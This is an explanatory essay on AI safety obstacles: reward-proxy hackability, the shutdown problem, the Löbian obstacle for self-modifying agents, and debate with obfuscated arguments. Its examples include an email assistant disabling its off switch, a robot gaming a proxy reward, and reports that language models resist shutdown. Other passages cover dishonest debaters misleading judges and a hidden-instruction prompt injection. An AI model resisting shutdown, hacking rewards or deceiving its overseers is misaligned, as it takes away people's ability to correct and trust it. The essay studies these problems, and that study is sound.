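If the assistant can also choose at random, it might send a full answer 25% of the time and nothing otherwise, which gives a proxy score of 0.25 and a true value of 0.5. Always sending the short reply gives a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Training could therefore replace the short replies with the random mixture, which would improve the score and make the service worse.

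The same example shows how the proof works. The short reply is worth as much as a mixture of 50% full answers and 50% silence by the true reward, but only as much as silence by the proxy. Any mixture in between, such as one with 25% full answers, is therefore worse than the short reply by the true reward and better by the proxy. To avoid this, the proxy must place every policy at the same point between the best and the worst as the true reward does, which makes the two rankings identical. This version of the proof assumes that an AI can pick a whole strategy at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues use a harder geometric argument for AIs that choose afresh at each step.

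### Fewer policies or small mistakes

A developer can drop the condition that the AI may use any stochastic policy. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is that any finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones in a finite environment, has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this needs one more condition. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a single line. With two policies they always do, and the theorem fails because a proxy can only rank the policies correctly, tie them or reverse them, which makes it a copy, trivial or hackable, respectively. An unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy therefore needs at least three policies, as in the email example.

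The second theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that the developer has chosen it. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Restricting the policies is also unrealistic for language models, which normally choose their words at random, according to probabilities that training adjusts in small steps.

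A developer can instead tolerate small mistakes in the ranking. Suppose the developer considers only email assistants that send full answers at least 95% of the time. One that sends 95% full answers and 5% short replies has a true value of 1.95. Another that sends 96% full answers and ignores the other 4% of people has a higher proxy score but a true value of 1.92. The proxy is still hackable, as the first theorem requires, but choosing the second assistant over the first lowers the true value by only 0.03. Every assistant in this group has a true value of at least 1.9, and the best possible is 2.

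Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest counting only reversals above a certain size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works this out for a related problem, in which an AI plans with an inaccurate model of the world. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities for the next step are off by at most δ. The model and reality will never disagree about two policies by more than ε points each, provided that the AI looks no further ahead than

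H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2 steps.

If the developer can accept disagreements of up to one point and the model is off by at most 1%, the AI can safely plan about 11 steps ahead. Making the model 100 times as accurate raises that to about 101 steps. But the developer can't use this formula without knowing how wrong the model is, and nobody knows this for an AI acting in the open world.

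Whether reward hacking will ruin a particular plan is mostly a question for experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues trained AIs on deliberately imperfect proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also thought in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid it with some care. They recommend using a learned reward only to train a system in a controlled setting, and then checking the result before anyone relies on it. This is sensible, but it makes the plan depend on tests, which an AI may recognise as tests.

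### An assistant that leaves its off switch alone

If an AI turns out to want the wrong thing, people may hope to switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well.

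These requirements are hard to combine. Suppose the email assistant values finishing the day's messages at 10 and being switched off halfway at 4. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 50% chance of being switched off, so it can expect 7. If it disables the button, it gets 10 minus 1 for the time and effort, so it will disable the button. If the two values were swapped, it would press the button itself.

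The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that he makes six assumptions about the agent. For example, its preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, and they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). It also plans by working backwards from its last decision. Under these assumptions, an agent that can affect the button acts on its preferences between the results, so it prevents its shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on.

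The company could try to make the assistant value both outcomes at exactly 10, but it would have to keep the two values equal at all times. If one more easy message arrives, staying on becomes worth slightly more than 10, and the assistant again has a reason to protect itself.

Thornley proposes dropping a different condition, completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't choose between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo may still be unable to choose when the Rome trip becomes five euros cheaper. If she had valued the two trips exactly equally, the discount would have made her prefer Rome.

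In Thornley's proposal, the agent has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. If the email assistant were shut down at noon, it would prefer to have answered 20 messages by then rather than 10. It would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at six, however many messages it answered by either time. It would therefore have a reason to work well, but no reason to spend effort changing when it stops.

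### What incomplete preferences cost

An assistant that has no preference about when it is shut down also has no reason to prevent an accidental shutdown or to keep a stranger away from the button. People would have to protect it themselves. That is probably acceptable for an email assistant, but it is a more serious drawback for an AI that runs a hospital's ventilators.

A more theoretical objection is that gaps in preferences can lead an agent into bad trades. Suppose the assistant expects to answer 20 messages by noon. It swaps this for a plan to answer 30 by six, since it has no preference between the two. It then swaps that for a plan to answer only 10 by noon, for the same reason. Each swap was permissible, but the assistant has ended up with a worse plan than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Critics can then ask whether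 an agent that follows enough such rules will start to behave as though its preferences were complete, in which case Thornley's theorem would apply to it again.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the practical objection that the proposed solutions carry a high safety tax, meaning developers would have to give up too much to use them. If this is true, companies under competitive pressure might not adopt them, even though the solutions could still work.

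*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also argues for dropping the condition that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. An assistant could then rank obeying the shutdown button above answering any number of messages. But it might neglect its work completely to make the button even slightly more reliable.

The same paper argues for making the AI uncertain about what people want. If the AI aims to satisfy those wants but isn't sure what they are, an attempt to switch it off gives it useful information. But this brings back the problem of learning preferences from people who make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. For example, an assistant that is sure its owner is pressing the off button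 by mistake has a reason to stop her.

In an early test of these ideas, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to do well in whichever they chose. This is some evidence that training can produce the behaviour, but these agents are far simpler than a system that understands what an off switch is.

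Current language models may not meet Thornley's assumptions, since their preferences can change with the wording of a question. That doesn't show they are safe to switch off, because the theorem covers only agents that meet the assumptions. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks lead some of the most capable language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to make tests of how an AI responds to shutdown easier to produce, by turning any record of an AI's actions into one.

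### Are safe systems infinitely rare?

A more sweeping objection is that training can't produce a safe system, because almost none of the possible systems are safe. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, states this in terms of measure, which generalises length, area and volume. A single point on a line, for example, has measure zero. Yao claims that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have measure zero among all possible settings, which would make them "an infinitely thin target" for training.

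Even if this were true, it wouldn't show that developers can't get close enough. If someone draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of getting exactly 0.5 is zero, but the chance of landing within 0.01 of it is 0.02. A plan that needs exactly 0.5 will fail, but one that can tolerate an error of 0.01 has a reasonable chance of succeeding within a few dozen attempts.

Training by gradient descent moves a network towards a target in steps instead of drawing one at random. Steps can get close to a target quickly. For example, a process that starts at 0.9 and halves its distance to 0.5 at every step is within 0.0004 of 0.5 after ten steps, though gradient descent is much less reliable than this. Yao estimates that finding a safe network with a million parameters by random sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts. That number is so large because the space of possible networks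 is large, whatever one is looking for in it, so the same reasoning would imply that nobody could train a network to recognise cats.

Yao has a separate theorem that training will almost never reach the safe set. But one of its assumptions is that almost every training run that starts outside the safe set stays outside it, which is nearly the conclusion. The justification is that a typical curve misses such a thin target, as a line drawn at random through a room will miss a given speck of dust. But developers choose training methods that lead towards the behaviour they want, so training doesn't follow a typical curve.

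The proof that safe networks have measure zero also seems to contain a mistake. In the proof, a network is safe if its safety margin is at least some amount, say 0.1, and the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. The proof then relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. But if a network's margin is 0.2, continuity means that every small enough change leaves the margin above 0.1. The network is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, which together have positive measure. For example, a network that firmly refuses every request will still refuse them all after a tiny change to its parameters.

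### How much error is acceptable

Yao anticipates the reply about tolerating small errors, and claims that any impossibility result of this kind for perfect safety also holds when some error is allowed. The proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true. Every system that fails at most once in 1,000 uses also fails at most once in 100, but many systems meet only the looser standard.

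An experiment in *The Alignment Trap* also counts against the claim. Yao generated 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. Such policies are rare, but a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one.

Yao has a better argument that safe systems may be hard to recognise. It shows that no known method can quickly check every possible system whose inputs are m bits long if the acceptable error rate is below 2^−m. Yao also says that society will demand an error rate of about one in a billion from powerful AI, and that this falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. But 2^−m gets smaller as systems get more complex, so one in a billion is below it only if m is 29 or less. A computer could test all 537 million inputs of a system that small. Checking bigger systems for an error rate of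 one in a billion may still be very hard, but this proof doesn't show that it is.

The other preprint, Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), argues that any network powerful enough to be useful is full of "catastrophic" points, where a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in behaviour. One of its main theorems is about a randomly chosen network, so it has the same problem as the measure-zero argument.

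For the most common type of network, the preprint counts the boundaries where an artificial neuron switches on as catastrophic. The network's output changes slope at these boundaries but doesn't jump. For example, a neuron that turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones alone gives 0 for an input of −0.01 and 0.01 for an input of 0.01, a difference too small to be catastrophic. In one worked example, the maximum complexity of a safe network is about 0.000028, where complexity means something like the number of neurons or parameters, so even a network with a single neuron would far exceed the limit.

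Yao concedes in this preprint that many tasks tolerate some mistakes, that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, and that training favours stable regions that work well on the training data. Yao still claims that none of this guarantees good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or on inputs that an adversary has searched for.

That claim is much weaker than the title, and there is good evidence for it. Researchers have repeatedly made networks misclassify images by changing them in ways too small for a person to notice. An email company should therefore expect somebody to eventually write a message that makes its assistant misbehave, and should limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

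## Solved, avoided and standing obstacles

An email company might limit what its assistant can do once someone has tricked it. This change to the plan makes the weakness matter less, but the assistant is still just as easy to trick. People answer many objections this way, and they can easily lose track of whether anyone has removed the obstacle or only avoided it.

Take the stranger who hides an instruction in white text at the bottom of a message. The obstacle is that the assistant can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. This could end in five ways:

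- Researchers solve the problem as stated, with a training method after which the assistant always tells the two apart.
- The company relaxes the goal and accepts an assistant that spots 99.9% of hidden instructions.
- The company avoids the problem with another design, in which the assistant has no access to passwords and so has none to give away.
- The company moves the problem to another part of the plan by having the owner approve every reply. The plan now depends on her noticing a bad one at the end of a long day.
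- The obstacle is left standing, and the company either drops the product or sells it anyway and records the danger as a residual doubt.

It is easy to mistake a problem that has moved for a solved one, because the step that used to fail now looks fine. A reader can check by writing out the plan's claims again and looking for new ones. One repair can do several of these things at once. For example, Thornley's answer to the shutdown problem relaxes a condition on the agent's preferences and moves some of the work to people, who have to keep strangers away from the button.

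### Impossible, too slow or just unsolved

A critic who says a problem can't be solved may mean that a solution is impossible in principle, that nobody will find one in the time available, or only that nobody has found one so far.

Claims that a problem is impossible to solve, that there isn't enough time to solve it, and that it is still unsolved need different evidence. A claim that something is impossible in principle needs a proof, and a single working example refutes it. A claim that there isn't enough time needs estimates of how long the work will take and how long people have to do it. If the work takes 15 years and dangerous systems arrive in 10, the plan fails, but slowing AI development by five years would rescue it, whereas no delay would help if the problem were impossible. Anyone can check that a problem is unsolved by reading published research, but the claim may be out of date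 a month later.

In 2022 Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Other specialists dispute much of it. He wrote that none of the difficulties on the list was impossible to solve in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work, but he didn't think anyone was on course to find those ideas in time. He also argued that the ideas have to work on the first try with a system capable of killing everyone, whereas scientists can usually fail as often as they need to.

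Yudkowsky already believes that alignment is possible, so a proof of it wouldn't answer him. Good evidence that developers will have more time, or can learn what they need from systems too weak to be dangerous, would count against him. He expected the objection about time and replied that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so a less careful developer would soon catch up with any that held back. People can dispute this claim about companies and governments without knowing any mathematics.

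### The Löbian obstacle

If an AI can write a better version of itself, which can write a better one still, and so on, its makers will want every version to keep the goals of the first. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, called "tiling" because the pattern repeats. In the strictest form of the plan, each agent must prove that its successor is safe before switching it on. LessWrong's reference entry on *tiling agents* describes this kind of trust as a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true.

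The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, let φ be any statement in its language, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

One might expect a good system to prove "if T proves it, it's true" about every statement. The theorem means that T can prove this only about statements it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

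1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Logicians know how to build a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ".
3. If T proves L, it also proves that it does, and from these two facts it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Together with the first step, this gives □L → φ.
5. But that is what L says, so T has now proved L.
6. T therefore proves □L as well, and with step 4 it proves φ.

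Suppose an agent, A, acts only when T proves the action is safe. A is considering whether to switch on a successor, B, that follows the same rule.

1. B is worth building because it will think of actions that A hasn't considered.
2. To approve B, A must prove in T that every action B takes will be safe.
3. A can easily prove that B will take an action only if T proves the action is safe.
4. To get from there to the action being safe, A needs T to prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action open to B.
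5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The actions open to B include deleting all of the owner's email, which T can't prove safe unless T proves falsehoods.
6. So A can't approve B.

This is called the Löbian obstacle. A couldn't approve B even if B were an exact copy of A. This is worse than the familiar problem that some safe changes have no proof, which only makes a verifier incomplete.

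Using a stronger formal system only delays the obstacle. Let T1 be T with an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T1. If the makers add 100 such axioms, each covering the system before it, the line of successors ends after 100 generations, each reasoning in a weaker system than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time, so the obstacle doesn't depend on assuming unlimited computing power.

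### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that approves any successor it considers 99.99% likely to be safe never needs the statement that T can't prove. This removed a reason to think that such agents couldn't trust their successors, but Armstrong didn't show that they could.

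In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supplied part of what was missing. They published logical induction, a way to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

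Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm like this comes to trust its own later judgement. If it assumes today that next year it will give some statement a probability above 90%, then under that assumption it already gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more. This is close to the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out for A. It is possible here because the trust is approximate and never amounts to a proof.

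Logical induction didn't provide a plan for safe successors. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so an agent could trust its successor's mathematics completely and still have no idea whether the successor would pursue the same goals.

Demski and colleagues work on that gap by looking for conditions under which an expected utility maximiser keeps its properties as it changes. They also study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. They describe their work as a sketch of basic results. Researchers were still working on simple cases twelve years after the obstacle got its name.

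### Systems that never prove anything

Many people would object that none of this ever applied to systems trained the way today's are. A language model doesn't look for a proof before it acts. When a company trains a successor, it uses gradient descent and then runs tests, and Löb's theorem doesn't affect either step.

In an old online discussion, one of MIRI's defenders replied with the example of a mind that changes itself a billion times, relying on ordinary human judgement to approve each change. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the mind will make about 1,000 bad changes. To keep the total risk below 5%, the chance per change would have to be about one in 20 billion. The defender knew of no way for a person to be that sure of most of the changes without formal proof.

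This is a good argument against approving a billion changes by intuition, but it doesn't show that anyone has to do so. If a company makes ten major changes to a model and people examine each one, a 0.5% risk per change keeps the total risk below 5%. Developers can also keep part of the system fixed. The email assistant that rewrites itself every night but can't alter its password filter doesn't face the Löbian obstacle, because its engineers decided to trust the filter and the assistant doesn't have to.

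The objection is right that the Löbian obstacle doesn't block current plans, because developers have given up on proving that a successor is safe. But they still have to trust the successor, and that trust now depends on the quality of their evidence. In the plan to automate alignment research, people have to use a large body of research by AI systems to judge whether the next system is safe, and their judgement could be wrong for reasons unrelated to logic.

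### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate has a longer record of attempted repairs. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems narrow their argument to a smaller point in each round until a person can settle it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, where the code uses a standard library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the software.

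Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win, and blocked most of them. Debaters dodged questions, so the rules made them state explicit claims and objections. They also used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later. The fix was to save a copy of the AI when it makes a statement and let its opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy. Some debaters could keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question, so the rules were changed to deduct points for choosing where the debate went next.

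### A flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

Take a 617-digit number N that is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater argues that N is prime:

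1. If N weren't prime, it would have a factor between 2 and the square root of N.
2. Divide that range into ten parts, chosen so that a factor seems equally likely to be in each.
3. There is no factor in the first part, none in the second, and so on up to the tenth.
4. Therefore N is prime.

Nine of the ten claims in step 3 are true, and the honest debater can only guess which one to challenge. If she chooses the false one, her opponent divides that part into ten again. After three rounds she has a one-in-1,000 chance of having chosen the false claim every time, and it would take about 300 rounds to reach a single number that the judge could check.

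An honest debater facing a long, false argument can tell the judge that one of its claims must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge believes debaters who say this, no long argument will succeed, and if the judge ignores them, false long arguments will succeed.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the example about primes would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They worry more about their physics problems, where they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, and argues that the claim supports the answer. The debater then does the same for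 each new claim. In their formal version, every false claim splits into two claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

Honest arguments were long too. In one comparison, Barnes and Christiano had about 30 claims after laying out less than half of the honest argument. The two sides hardly disagreed about the lowest-level claims. The widest gap between their probabilities was about 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to pick the right side.

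If the debaters wrote out every step, a checker could read them all. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras built a version of debate on this idea in 2024, and it avoids obfuscated arguments completely. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be too long for an AI to write out in a form people can judge, even when the AI's own version is short. The original proposal was attractive because it seemed to make it unnecessary to write everything out.

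### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed what each debater has to do. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. An estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true instead of looking for the mistake. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

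In the argument about primes, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the claim she picks will usually be true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides the range again, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing by obfuscating, even though nobody has found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice, on average over many questions, using not much more computing power than she does. But the computing power his estimates require grows eightfold with every extra claim Alice may use in a round. Ten claims multiply it by about a billion, so each round can include only a few claims.

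Bob could also use low probabilities to defeat an honest argument. To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable, which means that small errors about the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

Suppose that 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and that the conclusion follows the majority. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If 50 of them, chosen at random, are always wrong, each has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 300 steps that all have to be right, one wrong step is enough to ruin the conclusion. If one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each has a one-in-300 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 300.

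If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one and rejects both. Stability is needed for the method to be useful, but not for it to be safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to require stability wherever evidence is uncertain, as in medicine or law. For mathematics, where one wrong step ruins a proof, they suggest having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check.

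The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among its authors.

Barnes admired the proof but thought the title was misleading. The problem she had posed was how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she had always accepted that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol handled the examples she had started with. Her criticism seems right, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues made debate safe against obfuscation by relaxing the goal, which puts honest debaters with delicate arguments at a disadvantage.

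### How far the repair can go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random to continue with. If Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her when most of them don't, she must be lying about at least a quarter of the papers she counts on her side, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a lie. If she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single lie could give her the majority, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

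Bob catches a lie over d rounds with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds, 99 claims per round and a ρ of 4, that is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose the lie. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. The new guarantee also holds for every question, whereas the older one held only on average.

Li and colleagues then proved that nobody can do much better under the usual assumptions. If debaters and judge can learn what people would say only by asking them, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, each of those needs ten more, and each of those needs another ten, then ρ is 10, d is 3, and there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. To be right 90% of the time, a judge would have to check at least 800 of them.

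These proofs all assume that the person at the end of the debate judges correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. For example, if people tend to believe cheerful claims, Alice can steer every debate towards one.

Debate has had mixed results in experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested it on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.61%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value is 1.0, so this isn't evidence of a benefit. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% in one comparison and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though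 the drop may be due to chance.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model with a weaker AI as the judge. The model exploited the judge less, but its accuracy levelled off below what training on checkable answers can reach. The critic learned to point out mistakes much more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the right solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger, which is a bad sign for a method meant for superhuman AI.

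Little of this bears directly on obfuscated arguments. A researcher who replied to Barnes agreed that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wants better-trained judges who study each question closely. She would check whether they reach the right answer very reliably, because beating a poor baseline proves little.

### Signs that an obstacle will last

Nobody can tell for certain which obstacles will last, but three signs are worth looking for.

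One sign of a standing obstacle is that every repair recreates it. If quite different designs fail in the same place, the cause is probably in the goal they share. For example, the Löbian obstacle recurs for agents that act only on proofs, because each stronger formal system brings back the same difficulty one level up, but it doesn't recur for agents that use probabilities. In debate, the repairs for evasive and ambiguous debaters held, so those weren't standing obstacles, but none of the repairs stopped obfuscation. Two later protocols that work quite differently were both limited by the same quantity, ρ, which suggests that unstable arguments are hard for any protocol of this type. This evidence is weaker because some of the same people designed both protocols and made the same assumptions about human judgement.

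Another sign is that the relaxed version gives up what the plan was for. A relaxation that loses little deals with the obstacle in practice. The relaxation for the Löbian obstacle is to accept a high probability instead of a proof. That is enough for ten supervised changes, but a plan with a billion unsupervised changes needs near-certainty about each one, and nobody has shown that reasoning with probabilities can supply it.

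How useful debate is depends on whether the questions people need to ask have stable arguments. The question of whether a drug works usually does, but the question of whether an AI is safe to release may not, since a safety case is a chain of claims that all have to hold. If the chain is short, a judge could check every claim, as with the 1,000 in the example above. But with ten claims per round and nine rounds there are a billion, and a debate would do no better than reading them all. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions need arguments too long and too fragile to verify like this. If they are right, debate can't do much of what it was meant to do. Nobody seems to have measured how many safety questions have stable arguments, and that would now be more useful to know than another proof about the stable ones.

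The last sign that an obstacle is permanent is that the impossibility proof uses only conditions the plan needs, so no redesign can avoid the obstacle by dropping one. Löb's theorem blocks A because A acts only on proofs and seeks a successor that uses the same formal system. A plan for safe AI needs neither condition, so most plans can avoid this obstacle. It is permanent only for people who insist on proof at every step.

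The result by Li and colleagues assumes that debaters know nothing about human judgement except what they learn by asking. The plan requires people to have the final say, but it doesn't require debaters to be this ignorant. Language models learn from so much human writing that they can often guess what a person would say. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might relax this assumption, but they doubt that the standard mathematical way of relaxing it would work, because it would be like reading the code that produces a person's judgement. Debate about long and delicate arguments remains unsolved, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

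## Public technical forums, forecasts and bets

Nobody can prove that an obstacle will last, so people have to judge whether it will, and in AI safety they have done much of this in public. Critics of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research replied on LessWrong, a website where specialists and amateurs argue about AI and other subjects. A smaller sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, covers only alignment.

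### How the forums work

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, which started in 2009, and publish a post or comment on someone else's. Moderators check newcomers' first contributions and limit how often people with low scores can write. Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, which started in 2018. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can reply.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes count for more from people whose own writing has earned many votes. Readers can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. LessWrong also holds a yearly review in which people reassess posts that are at least a year old.

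A critic on a public technical forum doesn't need a job at an AI company or an editor's approval, and may get an answer the same day. Claims stay online and dated, so people can check years later who was right.

The forums also have weaknesses. Nobody has to answer an objection, however good, and nobody has the authority to rule on it. Votes can also reflect agreement instead of quality. If 700 of 1,000 readers already share an author's view, and everyone votes according to whether they agree, the author's post will score 400 and an equally good post on the other side will score −400. Separate votes on agreement help, but only if readers can admit that a comment they disagree with is good.

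### A tool that only gives advice

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute wanted to find out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that are good for people, which it called "Friendly" goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, partly because of how it was run and partly for technical reasons.

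One of Karnofsky's objections was that the plan was extraordinarily dangerous even if the institute did everything right. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that an AI's goals were safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

His best-known objection came with an alternative. Google Maps compares possible routes, gives each a score, and shows the user the best one. It doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky described the difference between such a "tool" and an "agent" in two steps:

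1. Both calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D.
2. The tool explains A and its likely results to the user, while the agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool's version of the second. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way, so people should expect advanced AI to do the same by default. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since it isn't instructed to maximise a quantity in the world. People could also use a very capable tool to research how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier work unnecessary.

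Karnofsky answered three replies he had already heard. Some people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. He suggested stopping the process after a set number of rounds, which would produce a better tool. Others worried that a tool would do something dangerous to get more data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more. Others said someone would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theory, so it would make more sense to work on stopping people from launching unsafe agents.

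Nobody on a forum has to answer or listen, so Karnofsky also promised to consider up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially approved, though he couldn't promise to read every comment. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute and had already read a draft, conceded that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but ones the institute had never clearly answered. He put the objection about tools in the second group, so he accepted that the institute's writing had a gap, but not that its plan did.

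### Yudkowsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied about a month later. He conceded that an AI that only makes plans and never rewrites itself might be the best design, and that building one would remove part of the work. But he argued that research on safe goals would still be necessary, because "show the user a plan" is much easier to say in English than to turn into a program.

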